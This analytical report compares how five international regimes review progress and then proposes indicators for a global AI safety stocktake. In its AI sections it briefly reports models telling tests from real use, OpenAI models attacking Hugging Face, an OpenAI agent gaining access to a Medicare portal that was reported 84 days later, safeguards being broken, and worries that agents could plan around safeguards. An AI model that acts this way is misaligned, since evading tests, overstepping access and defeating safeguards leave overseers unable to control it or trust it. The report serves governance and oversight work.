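The technical work depended on a task force that the parties still had to launch at the 2026 conference in Antalya, Türkiye. Hindustan Times warned that if they failed, a full count of how the world is adapting could slip to 2033. The conference did not adopt its main political text, after a dispute over fossil fuels, but Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reported that delegates approved the task force separately. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*,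 an account from the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) list the adaptation decision among several that they consider weak.

UNFCCC's *Global goal on adaptation* (2026), a draft of the decision dated 19 November, would have countries report on their tests until the end of August 2027 and the task force finish that November. If the adopted text kept those dates, countries would have about a year to gather data with agreed methods before the second stocktake ends in 2028. Information gathering and technical discussion for the first stocktake took almost two years, so work on the second will probably begin before the methods are final. In *Next Steps for the Belem Adaptation Indicators* (2026), C2ES expects the indicators to be an important source for that stocktake once they are ready. But reviewers will have at most one reading by 2028,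 and they need two to see a trend.

UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), the draft of Antalya's failed political text, shows the difference between the two goals. On emissions, it records progress from more than 4 °C of expected warming to around 2.6 °C if countries carry out their plans in full. On adaptation, it can only commend the 96 parties that had submitted national adaptation plans. That is about half of the parties, so reviewers could fairly conclude that there are too few plans, but they could not tell how many people the plans protect.

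A numerical target does not help if the parties leave out the baseline. In Belém, countries had also called for efforts to at least triple adaptation finance by 2035. In Antalya they could not agree on a baseline or on how to track progress, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Zanetor Agyeman-Rawlings, a Ghanaian minister speaking for the African negotiators, criticised the proposed political text for lacking a clear baseline. A baseline of $25 billion a year would make the target $75 billion, and a baseline of $40 billion would make it $120 billion. The same donor payments could meet the lower target and fall far short of the higher one. The Copenhagen Accord's 2 °C limit also lacked a baseline, which negotiators added within a year.

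### The Sustainable Development Goals

In 2015 UN members adopted 17 goals for 2030, covering subjects from hunger to clean energy, and divided them into 169 targets. Many of the targets have numbers, such as fewer than 70 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births, while others are worded more like the adaptation goal. An expert group developed indicators, which the General Assembly adopted in July 2017, according to the secretary-general's progress report (United Nations, 2026).

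Two kinds of review use this list. UN staff publish a global report every year, with data from more than 50 international and regional organisations, according to IISD's *Secretary-General's SDG Progress Report Urges Building on Proven Successes*. Governments also present voluntary national reviews at a UN forum, usually in July. Each government decides when to present its review and what to include, and other countries may ask questions, but nobody grades the review. These reviews are useful for comparing experiences, but a government with bad results has a strong incentive to write about other things.

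The global report reaches firmer conclusions. The United Nations' *Key Messages* (2026), which summarises the latest edition, reports that 36% of the targets with trend data are on track or making moderate progress, 49% are moving too slowly, and 15% have fallen below their 2015 levels. Only 139 of the 169 targets have trend data, so these shares correspond to about 50, 68 and 21 targets, and the direction of the other 30 is unknown.

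The share of targets on track depends heavily on how "on track" is defined. The UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a separate group of researchers, projects that the world will achieve only 16% of the targets by the deadline (Daily Tribune, *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong*, 2026). Both figures can be right, because moderate progress on a target may still be too slow to meet the deadline.

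Changes in the definition can also look like progress. The UN's share of SDG targets on track appears to double in a year, from 17% in ThePrint's *Only 17% of SDG targets on track* (2024) to 35% in SDG News' *UN’s António Guterres Warns Only 35% of Global Goals on Track* (2025). The 17% counted only targets fully on track, while the 35% almost certainly included moderate progress, as the 36% for 2026 does. More data can also change the share. A decade ago the UN had no data for half of the indicators and now it has some for nearly all of them, so the set of targets counted has changed too.

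The count also gives every target the same weight. Nearly a billion people have gained safely managed drinking water since 2015, yet this moves the total no more than a minor administrative target would. Reviewers learn more from the individual indicators. Maternal mortality, for example, is still nearly three times the global target, so it would have to fall by almost two-thirds. That required fall is as clear as the 43% cut in emissions that the parties in Dubai compared with their pledges, but it applies to only one target.

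No one can add up the shortfalls on the 169 targets of the Sustainable Development Goals, because years of schooling and tonnes of fish have no common unit. The UN's nearest substitute is its estimate of the financing shortfall, $4 trillion a year. That figure measures how much more countries would have to spend, and it depends on assumptions about how much each dollar achieves.

### The biodiversity framework

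Countries adopted the Kunming–Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework in 2022 to halt and reverse the loss of nature by 2030. Several of its 23 targets for that year are numerical. Governments promised to conserve 30% of the world's land and waters, restore 30% of degraded ecosystems, cut subsidies that harm nature by at least $500 billion a year, and raise $200 billion a year for conservation.

To track progress, the parties adopted headline indicators for countries to use in their national reports. These include the share of land and sea under protection and the Red List Index, which measures how close groups of species are to extinction. Climate scientists can convert methane into an equivalent amount of CO2, but ecologists have no accepted way to convert a coral reef into an equivalent amount of peat bog, so the indicators stay separate.

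Countries completed the first global review of the framework in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. *State of Biodiversity Action*, the report that provided the evidence, was published shortly before the talks and found the world off track to meet the 23 targets, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). The delegates noted "with deep concern" that the goal and the targets "will not be achieved" without much faster action, as Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reported. They also agreed on priorities up to 2030, called the Yerevan Pathway.

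The UN also found that nearly 90% of parties had set national targets, but fewer than half of those assessed were on track, according to Head Topics' *COP17 adopts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate biodiversity action through 2030*, a compilation of press reports.

The gaps were most precise for the financial targets. Developed countries missed their promise to provide poorer ones with at least $20 billion a year by 2025. About $2.4 trillion a year still goes to subsidies that can harm nature, according to Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity*. The promised cut of $500 billion would remove about a fifth of that. Organisers in Yerevan announced roughly $1.8 billion in new funding, less than 1% of the framework's annual funding target.

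None of this shows how much more countries would have to do for nature to stop declining. Climate scientists can calculate the emissions cut that a temperature limit requires, but the link between the 30% targets and extinctions is less well tested. Countries might meet some of the targets without stopping the decline. A government could, for example, protect 30% of its land by choosing deserts and mountains that nobody wanted to farm, while its species declined as before.

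The review also left governments free to carry on much as before. Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* quotes the Wildlife Conservation Society, which thought the conference gave a clearer picture of the crisis but lacked the ambition to solve it. The same could fairly be said of Dubai, where the parties had a temperature goal.

### The duty to disarm

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids its other parties from acquiring them. In return, Article VI commits all parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no target number of weapons and no deadline.

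Nuclear warheads would make a better shared measure than resilience or biodiversity, because they can in principle be counted and each country's total added to the others'. Independent researchers estimate that the world has about 12,000 warheads, down from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s. But the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never agreed that a falling total is what Article VI requires. Nuclear-armed states cite the reductions as proof of good faith, while many other countries point out that the same states are modernising the weapons they kept. International inspectors check that non-nuclear states are not diverting nuclear material, but no international body is responsible for counting warheads.

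The parties review the treaty about every five years and adopt a final document only if all of them accept it. In the 2000 document, the nuclear-armed states promised to eliminate their arsenals eventually, and in 2010 the parties agreed on a plan of 64 actions. They have not agreed on a final document since.

Each failure had a different immediate cause, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. In May 2026 the United States insisted on a passage faulting Iran that Iran refused to accept. Iran also wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, as an earlier version had.

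None of these disputes was about how many warheads the nuclear-armed states should have, but the disarmament goal may still have been part of the problem. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the conference's failure on the nuclear powers' resistance to discussing disarmament seriously, as well as on the Iran war. Elbahtimy (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the conference president's very early first draft brought the parties remarkably close to agreement, but the text they nearly agreed on had little in it. Inter Press Service reported that the final draft had weakened much of the language on the obligations of nuclear states. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, calls it very modest, because the parties would mainly have reaffirmed the treaty and the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. A successful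 conference would therefore have reaffirmed promises from 2010 without judging how far anyone had kept them.

Three failures in a row had never happened before in the treaty's history. The treaty remains in force and its parties must still follow its rules, but for sixteen years they have been unable to agree on a joint statement about whether they are getting closer to its goal.

### Peer review of nuclear power

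Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, countries aim for a high level of safety at nuclear power plants worldwide. The convention sets no numerical limit on accidents. National regulators set such limits, including the risk levels that British inspectors apply, but the parties to the convention do not combine them into a world total.

Their method is peer review. Every three years each country writes a report on how it keeps its plants safe, the other countries send written questions, and regulators then meet in Vienna to discuss the answers. The parties split into seven groups, which mix countries with large nuclear programmes and countries with no reactors. Each group identifies good practices and challenges for each member and agrees on a report by consensus.

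The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) covers the latest meeting, in April 2026. The parties had sent each other 5,481 written questions and answered 96% of them on time. The groups identified 22 good practices, 207 areas of good performance, 164 challenges and 57 suggestions. The parties also listed common problems, including ageing workforces, extreme weather and unreliable supply chains.

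This can help the people who do the work. A regulator who must answer hundreds of questions from foreign colleagues will probably look harder at its own weak points, and the next review returns to the same challenges. But the verdicts on individual countries are gentle. Lithuania's regulator, VATESI, announced in *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that all participants had agreed the country was properly fulfilling its obligations.

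The totals could not show whether nuclear power had become safer since the previous meeting. A rise in challenges might mean that plants were getting worse or that reviewers were getting stricter. The parties had introduced checklists to make the groups more consistent, at least in awarding praise, but still noted that the groups had used different evaluation methods and reached different outcomes. A country's result may therefore depend partly on its group.

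Participation is uneven as well. Of the 98 parties, 13 submitted no report and 11 did not attend. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, so their missing reports matter little for safety. It matters more that China, which runs one of the world's largest nuclear programmes, submitted its report late, and that Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, was one of three countries that did not answer the written questions they received. The convention has no penalty for these lapses. At the time of the meeting, only 12 countries had published their reports on the website of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and any country can keep its report off the site by objecting.

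### Which reviews can find that progress is too slow

| Regime | Form of the goal | Who measures | What reviewers can conclude | Latest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation under the Paris Agreement | Greater resilience, with 11 targets for 2030 and 59 voluntary indicators | Each country, on the indicators it chooses | How many countries have plans, and later perhaps trends on some indicators | 2023: no overall figure |
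| Sustainable Development Goals | 169 targets for 2030, many with numbers | UN staff, with data from over 50 organisations | Share of targets on track, and the distance left on each numbered target | 2026: 36% of 139 targets on track or making moderate progress |
| Biodiversity framework | Reverse the loss of nature by 2030, with 23 targets | Countries and the convention's staff | Whether the world is on course for each target, and how much money is missing | 2026: targets out of reach without much faster action |
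| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Negotiate disarmament in good faith, with no number or date | No official body | Whatever every party accepts | 2026: no agreed document, for the third time running |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | A high level of safety | Regulators from other countries | Strengths and problems of each country, and problems they share | 2026: 164 challenges and 22 good practices, with no overall verdict |

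Reviewers can find that progress is too slow when the parties have agreed in advance on an end point and a date. Many targets in the development goals and the biodiversity framework have both, and in 2026 the reviewers reported that the world would miss most of them. They needed a separate measure for each target, but not a physical measure of development or of nature as a whole. However, they cannot combine the shortfalls or work out which additional policies would close them, whereas UNEP can roughly do both with tonnes of CO2.

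Judging whether things have become better or worse requires only a baseline and a consistent method. The UN can report that 15% of development targets are below their 2015 level. Outside researchers can report that the number of warheads has fallen since the 1980s, though the NPT's parties do not do so jointly. The parties to the adaptation goal do not yet have a baseline or a common method, and their own decision prevents them from setting benchmarks. After 2028, their reviewers may be able to report improvement on some indicators but will have no agreed level to compare it with. Nuclear safety reviewers can give advice, but their method varies too much between review groups to establish a trend.

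The form of the goal also affects who gets the blame. Each of the 164 challenges that reviewers found belongs to a named country whose regulator can fix it. The finding that 64% of the world's development targets are going badly doesn't identify which governments are responsible, a weakness the climate stocktake shares by design.

### When the parties dispute the goal

The United States has missed its development targets, and the Sustainable Development Solutions Network concluded in its 2026 report that the country now actively opposes the whole approach, though most UN members remain committed to it. UN statisticians still publish the share of targets on track, because they do not need American approval to do so. The dispute therefore weakens the response to the figures but does not affect the figures themselves.

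In Yerevan the parties disagreed mainly about money. Some large economies wanted emerging economies to join the list of donors. After two weeks of argument, the parties agreed only to let volunteers "signal interest" in confidential consultations. Kenya said there had been no major winner or loser. The parties did not also have to negotiate how poor progress toward the targets had been, because a report had already covered that before the conference opened.

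The NPT's parties have no such report, so they have to agree on the assessment and the politics in one document, and a country that objects to a paragraph about a war can block the paragraphs about disarmament. The Zaporizhzhia plant shows how much the procedure matters. It contributed to the failure of the 2022 conference and came up again at the nuclear safety meeting of April 2026, where Russia wanted to report on the plant itself. Britain replied in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that only Ukraine was entitled to do so, and that reporting by a state that neither lawfully owns nor regulates a plant would undermine the entire review.

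The safety meeting nevertheless adopted its summary by consensus. Its president, Faizan Mansoor of Pakistan, had asked delegates to keep the discussion technical. The summary's main text mentions a party that can only partially meet its obligations because it has lost control of an installation in an armed conflict, but it does not name Ukraine or the plant. A footnote gives the plant's initials and refers readers to the president's own report for the statements of the countries that disagreed.

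That solution worked partly because the safety summary contains no overall judgement and commits no country to anything burdensome. Countries can cite an NPT document for decades as evidence of what the nuclear powers promised. Diplomats could use a similar footnote in a stricter review, but more countries would probably dispute the main text.

The failure in Antalya shows that a numerical goal does not prevent this kind of breakdown either. The European Union refused a final text that did not mention fossil fuels, Türkiye's attempts at compromise failed, and the parties went home without a joint statement on the 1.5 °C limit. Yet they were arguing about what to do and whom to name, and the estimate that existing plans lead to about 2.6 °C was available without a joint statement. By contrast, disarmament campaigners who left New York in May had no figure from the NPT's own reviews to quote,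 only the promises of 2010.

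## What a global AI stocktake could assess from indicators

UN statisticians can publish unwelcome figures on the development goals without any government's approval. AI now has two scientific bodies that could do similar work, and a UN forum where governments hear from one of them. None of the three has an agreed goal to measure progress against. A global stocktake of AI would therefore have to rely on indicators, which are measured quantities that each show part of the situation but don't define the goal.

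### Two scientific bodies and a forum

The older body, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in 2023. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes its original process, in which representatives of 30 countries, the European Union and the UN could comment and record dissent, but Bengio had the final say. His team used only published sources, which left out test results that companies kept private. The Irish representative objected to the "excessively negative" tone of the interim text.

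Bengio's team published the latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February. They reported that models had become harder to test reliably before release, partly because more of them could distinguish a test from real use. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such efforts were still voluntary. The report presents evidence and does not recommend policies.

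The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026), and they serve in a personal capacity. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 concluded that capabilities are "advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It found more than 40 types of governance instrument in use, mostly at company level. Few have a way to measure whether they work, as some come with no means of measurement and others count only inputs.

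The panel returned to the subject in September, in a brief on the attack on Hugging Face. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the attack's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities. The panel was more worried that safeguards designed today might fail once AI agents could understand them and plan around them. If so, a stocktake could establish that every safeguard was in place, but not how long they would keep working.

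The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it can report that most governments lack the staff to assess frontier models but cannot tell them to hire more. The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military AI, so a stocktake that drew on its work would omit military uses.

The two bodies agree on a great deal, but their findings are not independent, since Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and its report repeatedly cites the other body's report. The panel's members also include people with ties to developers, such as Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud. These members know things that academics do not, but they also have an interest in how the findings are presented.

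The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which receives the panel's work, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). The meeting ended with a co-chairs' summary of what had been said and where views were converging. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) explain in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that it could not do more because the Dialogue is a non-negotiating format, meets for two days a year and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. The next session is in New York in May 2027, and the panel's first comprehensive report is due in time to inform it.

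At present, the panel assesses without making recommendations, and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion that makes no decisions. Governments have not approved either scientific report. Pouget and colleagues had urged the UN to copy the IPCC, whose summaries government representatives approve line by line, and to leave a faster annual report on advanced AI to independent scientists elsewhere. The UN chose independent scientists for its own panel too. The panel's findings are probably blunter as a result, because governments tend to soften a text they must approve. But a government that disliked the results of an AI stocktake could say it had never accepted the science, which the parties in Dubai could not easily say about the IPCC's figures.

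### What companies and countries already report

The G7 agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through its Hiroshima process. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round.

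This is the closest AI equivalent to the two-yearly reports under the Paris Agreement, except that companies write the AI reports and no expert team reviews them. Stocktake reviewers could count the companies that replied and read what each claimed to do, but they would have trouble comparing the results because most of the answers are prose.

Campaign groups and academics publish scorecards that compare companies. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with AI risk, grades leading developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, the best of eight companies got a C+, and none got above a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster. Governments would hesitate to publish marks like these about each other's companies. The weakness of these scorecards is that the graders choose the criteria and can change them.

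The average score in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Between the two editions, the researchers added new criteria and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so a reader cannot tell from the averages how much of the fall came from changes in the companies' behaviour.

The most detailed attempt to assess countries is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. It assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August. It scored each country on 22 indicators under six headings, from laws and regulators to emergency response. It judged that 16 of the 24 had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, but only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses,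 and five for controlling how models are deployed.

Contributors to the assessment include Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and foreign academics, and the writing group asks readers not to treat the results as a ranking. A public arrangement also shows only that a country has prepared, so a government could score well on incident reporting before any company had reported an incident.

### A stocktake in four steps

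The Paris stocktake moves from collecting information to technical assessment and then to political consideration, and its results inform new pledges. An AI stocktake could follow the same order.

Governments would put the same questions to every participating developer and country, with a single deadline. The Hiroshima questionnaire is a reasonable start, but it would need to ask for dates and numbers, such as when each model came out, who outside the company had tested it, and how long the company took to report each serious incident. Much of this information is confidential, and the UN panel notes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. National AI safety institutes, which already run joint tests, could collect the confidential answers and publish only the totals.

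The UN panel would be the obvious choice for the technical assessment because its mandate covers documenting evidence. For each indicator, it would publish the latest value, the change since the last review, and how many developers or countries the figure covers. Whenever it changed a method, it would have to recalculate the earlier value to avoid repeating the Stanford problem. Bengio, quoted in The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, separates what scientists know about AI risk from what they can "plausibly" extrapolate, where experts still disagree. A technical report could do the same. The panel should publish the report before ministers arrive so that an unrelated dispute cannot hold it up, as disputes have held up reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

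Funding for a global AI stocktake is uncertain. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) lists the preliminary report's donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and one foundation, the Omidyar Network. A review that has to use the same method every time would need steadier funding.

Governments could hold the political step of a stocktake at the Dialogue, but they would need a new mandate to adopt conclusions there. The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in one resolution, which it could amend. Camelli and de Mooij propose that governments use the first two Dialogues to prepare a roadmap with six annexes. One annex would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and agreed levels at which developers must disclose information. It would supply the definitions a stocktake needs,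 and might be worth having even without the other five.

In the last step, each government and company would respond to the findings in its next pledge. The World Internet Conference's writing group suggests sorting dangers by how urgent they are and how severe their consequences could be. It recommends a quick response to fast-spreading fraud and monitoring for slow effects on employment. Where harm could be widespread and irreversible, it wants testing before release and the means to shut a system down afterwards. The group sets no numerical thresholds for urgency or severity, so governments would still have to argue over how to classify each danger.

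The requests could still be specific. If six of 24 countries have stable arrangements for reporting incidents, the conclusions could ask the other 18 to have them by the next review, which would be more precise than most requests climate negotiators made in Dubai.

### Five groups of indicators

The table lists one or two proposed indicators for each of five groups, which range from the source of the danger to the institutions meant to contain it.

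| Group | Indicator | Possible source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Best scores on standard tests, and time horizons | Epoch AI and METR | Tests stop registering progress once models pass them |
| Safeguards | Share of developers with a published safety framework, and effort needed to break a model's safeguards | Company documents and AI safety institutes | A framework may be weak, and testers may miss the easiest attack |
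| Incidents | Time taken to notify a government of a serious incident | Regulators | Incidents that nobody reports have no recorded delay |
| Independent testing | Share of frontier models that outsiders tested before release | AI safety institutes | Nobody keeps a full list of releases, and developers control access |
| Institutions | Share of countries with working arrangements for testing and incident reporting | World Internet Conference | It covers 24 countries and relies on public information |

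The table omits the number of incidents because better reporting raises the count. The time taken to report is harder to misread, since a shorter delay is almost always an improvement.

Counting frameworks is easy but treats careful and vague ones alike. The effort needed to break a safeguard is closer to what reviewers want to know. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts broke the safeguards of two models released six months apart, but the newer model took about 40 times as much effort. An indicator like this would show progress and keep reviewers from concluding that the safeguards were sound.

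The UN panel's figures show that test scores can track AI capability, but only until models approach the maximum score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning at doctoral level, it rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. Scores on GPQA Diamond can barely rise further, so reviewers would have to run old models on its harder replacement to keep a continuous record.

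### A trial run with recent data

Most of these indicators already have at least one reading.

| Indicator | Reading | What reviewers could report |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on Humanity's Last Exam | 45%, up from 8% in 16 months | Capability is rising quickly |
| Signatories of the Seoul commitments with a published framework | 12 of 20, late 2025 | Eight companies are behind on a promise |
| Models tested by outsiders before release | More than 30 systems evaluated by the UK institute by December 2025 | Testing is under way, but its coverage is unknown |
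| Time taken to notify a government | 84 days in one Australian case | Far longer than recent rules allow elsewhere |
| Countries with stable arrangements for reporting incidents | 6 of 24, August 2026 | A starting point for the next review |

The Seoul figure, from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, is the simplest. Twelve of the 20 signatories, or 60%, have published a framework, and reviewers could name the other eight. But the share depends on which companies they count. Seventeen Chinese companies, among them Baidu and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024, and five more joined an updated version in 2025. They promised to assess models before making them public, which is different from promising to publish a framework with thresholds. If a stocktake counted them alongside the Seoul signatories, and none of the additional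 companies had published a framework, the share would drop to about 30% even though no company had done less.

The share of models that outsiders test before release would be a more valuable indicator, but nobody can calculate it yet. The UK institute has tested more than 30 systems, but there is no matching count of releases. The closest figure may be a Stanford count, cited by the UN panel, of 107 notable models in 2025. Dividing 30 by 107 gives 28%, but the true share could be much higher or lower, because the institute's tests span more than one year, many notable models are not frontier models, and other evaluators also test models. Governments could fill this gap at little expense by requiring developers to register each frontier model on release and name any outside tester.

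In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government received notice 84 days later. The European Union's code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The 84-day delay was about 17 times the longest of these deadlines. These rules would not have required OpenAI to notify the Australian government, but they show what legislators consider reasonable.

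Legal deadlines usually run from the moment a company learns of an incident, but the 84 days run from the access itself, so they include both the time taken to notice it and the time taken to report it. A company that noticed on day 80 and reported on day 84 would need to pledge better monitoring, while one that noticed on the first day would need to pledge faster reporting. A stocktake should therefore ask when the company noticed the incident and when it reported it. It would also need many cases, since a single delay is weak evidence of the typical one. The worst delays would still be missing, because those incidents have not yet come to light.

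The readiness figure can mislead in a similar way. Six of 24 countries is a quarter of the countries, but not necessarily a quarter of the models. The United States produced 55% of the notable models in Stanford's count. If it were not among the six, the arrangements could cover at most 45% of those models, even if every other country adopted them. Reviewers should report the share of models covered alongside the share of countries.

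### What the readings add up to

Reviewers could compare each indicator with its last value to see which way it was moving. They could also establish coverage and delay, and check whether signatories had kept their promises. An AI stocktake could do better in several of these respects than the Paris one, which does not grade individual countries.

Reviewers could not establish from indicators whether all the measures together were enough. Suppose that by the next review all 20 Seoul signatories had frameworks, outsiders had tested every frontier model, companies had notified governments within a day, and all 24 countries had working arrangements. The world would almost certainly be safer, but reviewers still could not tell whether the remaining chance of an AI catastrophe was 5% or 0.05%, or whether a more capable generation of models had raised it. In its September brief, the UN panel did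 not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

The indicators are also most informative about the harms that matter least for this question. The World Internet Conference's writing group found strong evidence for fraud and cyberattacks because incidents are frequent. For catastrophic risks, it had to rely mainly on capability tests and expert assessments. A stocktake with dozens of well-measured indicators could look thorough but provide little evidence about the catastrophic risks that prompted it.

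Combining the indicators into one index would only hide the gap. Suppose each of the five groups has a 100-point scale, capability moves 30 points in the dangerous direction, and each of the other four improves by 10. With equal weights, the index improves by 2 points:

(4 × 10 − 30) ÷ 5 = 2

If capability counts double, the index worsens by about 3 points:

(4 × 10 − 2 × 30) ÷ 6 ≈ −3.3

The weights would come from a negotiation, and each government would favour the ones that made its own record look good.

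### The lag between a capability and its safeguard

One substitute for temperature that deserves closer testing is the time between a model first showing a dangerous ability and a safeguard against it meeting an agreed standard. Reviewers could measure this gap in months for every ability, whether in hacking or biology. The natural target is zero, which means that the safeguard is ready when the ability appears.

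Whether a safeguard counts as early or late can depend on the date it is measured against. OpenAI began monitoring its model Astra's work as an agent on 7 August 2026, 25 days before it confirmed that the model had Critical hacking ability, so the safeguard was early by that measure. Measured from July, when other OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, it was one to five weeks late. Both readings are defensible, though the first is more favorable to OpenAI.

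OpenAI's safeguard also protected only OpenAI's model. A global figure should measure the lag until every developer whose models have the ability has a safeguard in place. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, the lag may never end. The UN panel puts developers' ability to prevent misuse of such models at "almost none", because users can retrain them for malicious purposes.

The average delay between an AI ability appearing and a safeguard arriving is misleading if it leaves out abilities that still have no safeguard. Suppose reviewers track five abilities. Three got safeguards after 2, 4 and 6 months, and the other two still have none after 14 and 18 months. The average for the first three is 4 months, and it would still be 4 a year later if nothing changed. Including the other two at their current ages gives an average of 8.8 months now and 13.6 a year later. Only the second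 average rises while the two abilities remain without safeguards, so a stocktake would have to use it from the start.

Even a well-measured lag can improve while the danger grows. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every d months, a safeguard that arrives L months late faces models that can handle tasks

2^(L ÷ d)

times as long as when the ability first appeared. The UN panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for some software tasks. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of seven, the ratio is 1.8. If developers then cut the lag to four months while the doubling time also fell to four, the ratio would be 2. Reviewers would congratulate everyone on shortening the lag by a third, and the safeguards would be further behind the models than before.

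A forward-looking version might be more useful. The European code of practice asks companies to define at least one level of risk that their current models have not reached, and to estimate when a model might pass the highest level. Reviewers could collect these estimates and ask what safeguard each company expects to have by then. Unlike the other indicators, this would let governments learn about a gap before it opened. Companies would have a reason to forecast late dates, since that would postpone the work, but at the next stocktake reviewers could compare each forecast with what had happened.

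## Whether multi-year reviews can keep pace with AI

Reviewers at each stocktake could check the forecasts that companies made at the previous one, but this is useful only if the stocktakes are close enough together. Climate stocktakes are five years apart, which suits carbon dioxide because its concentration rises by less than 1% a year. Some AI test scores, however, have gone from near zero to near perfect in about 15 months.

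### The climate calendar

Countries launched the second global stocktake in Antalya on 18 November 2026, as allAfrica's *COP31 Deadlock Persists As Countries Launch New 'Climate Reality Check'* (2026) reported. According to UNFCCC's *The second global stocktake*, contributors can submit evidence until 28 February 2027, the technical assessment starts in June 2027, and the parties finish in November 2028. The next pledges are due in 2030. Evidence submitted in early 2027 therefore takes about three years to reach a pledge.

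The parties could shorten the cycle without amending the treaty, because they agreed to hold a stocktake every five years "unless otherwise decided", according to a UNFCCC document. Lately they have moved toward less frequent review. They had been holding a yearly dialogue on how countries were using the first stocktake, but Third World Network reports that they decided to end it in June 2026 and consider reviving it after the second stocktake.

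Annual meetings do not guarantee decisions either. The Antalya conference was the longest in the history of the annual climate talks, but countries never agreed on its main text, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). UNEP's yearly reports at least give governments new figures between stocktakes.

### What a doubling time implies over five years

METR's time horizons are the usual measure of how fast AI is improving. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizons of leading models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that METR's November update put the doubling time at 3.6 months.

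The table shows how much time horizons would grow at three doubling times.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 times | 11 times | 380 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 33,000 times |
| 3 months | 16 times | 256 times | 1 million times |

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will double 15 times between two stocktakes, growing about 33,000-fold. Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A task 33,000 times as long would take one person more than 600 years, and one 380 times as long would take about seven years.

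These figures illustrate how much a slow review could miss at a given speed, and are not forecasts of what AI will do in 2031. A small change in the doubling time makes a large difference over five years, and the estimated doubling time depends on which tasks METR chooses. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days for largely the same models. Over five years, a doubling time of 165 days gives 2,100-fold growth, while 131 days gives 16,000-fold growth.

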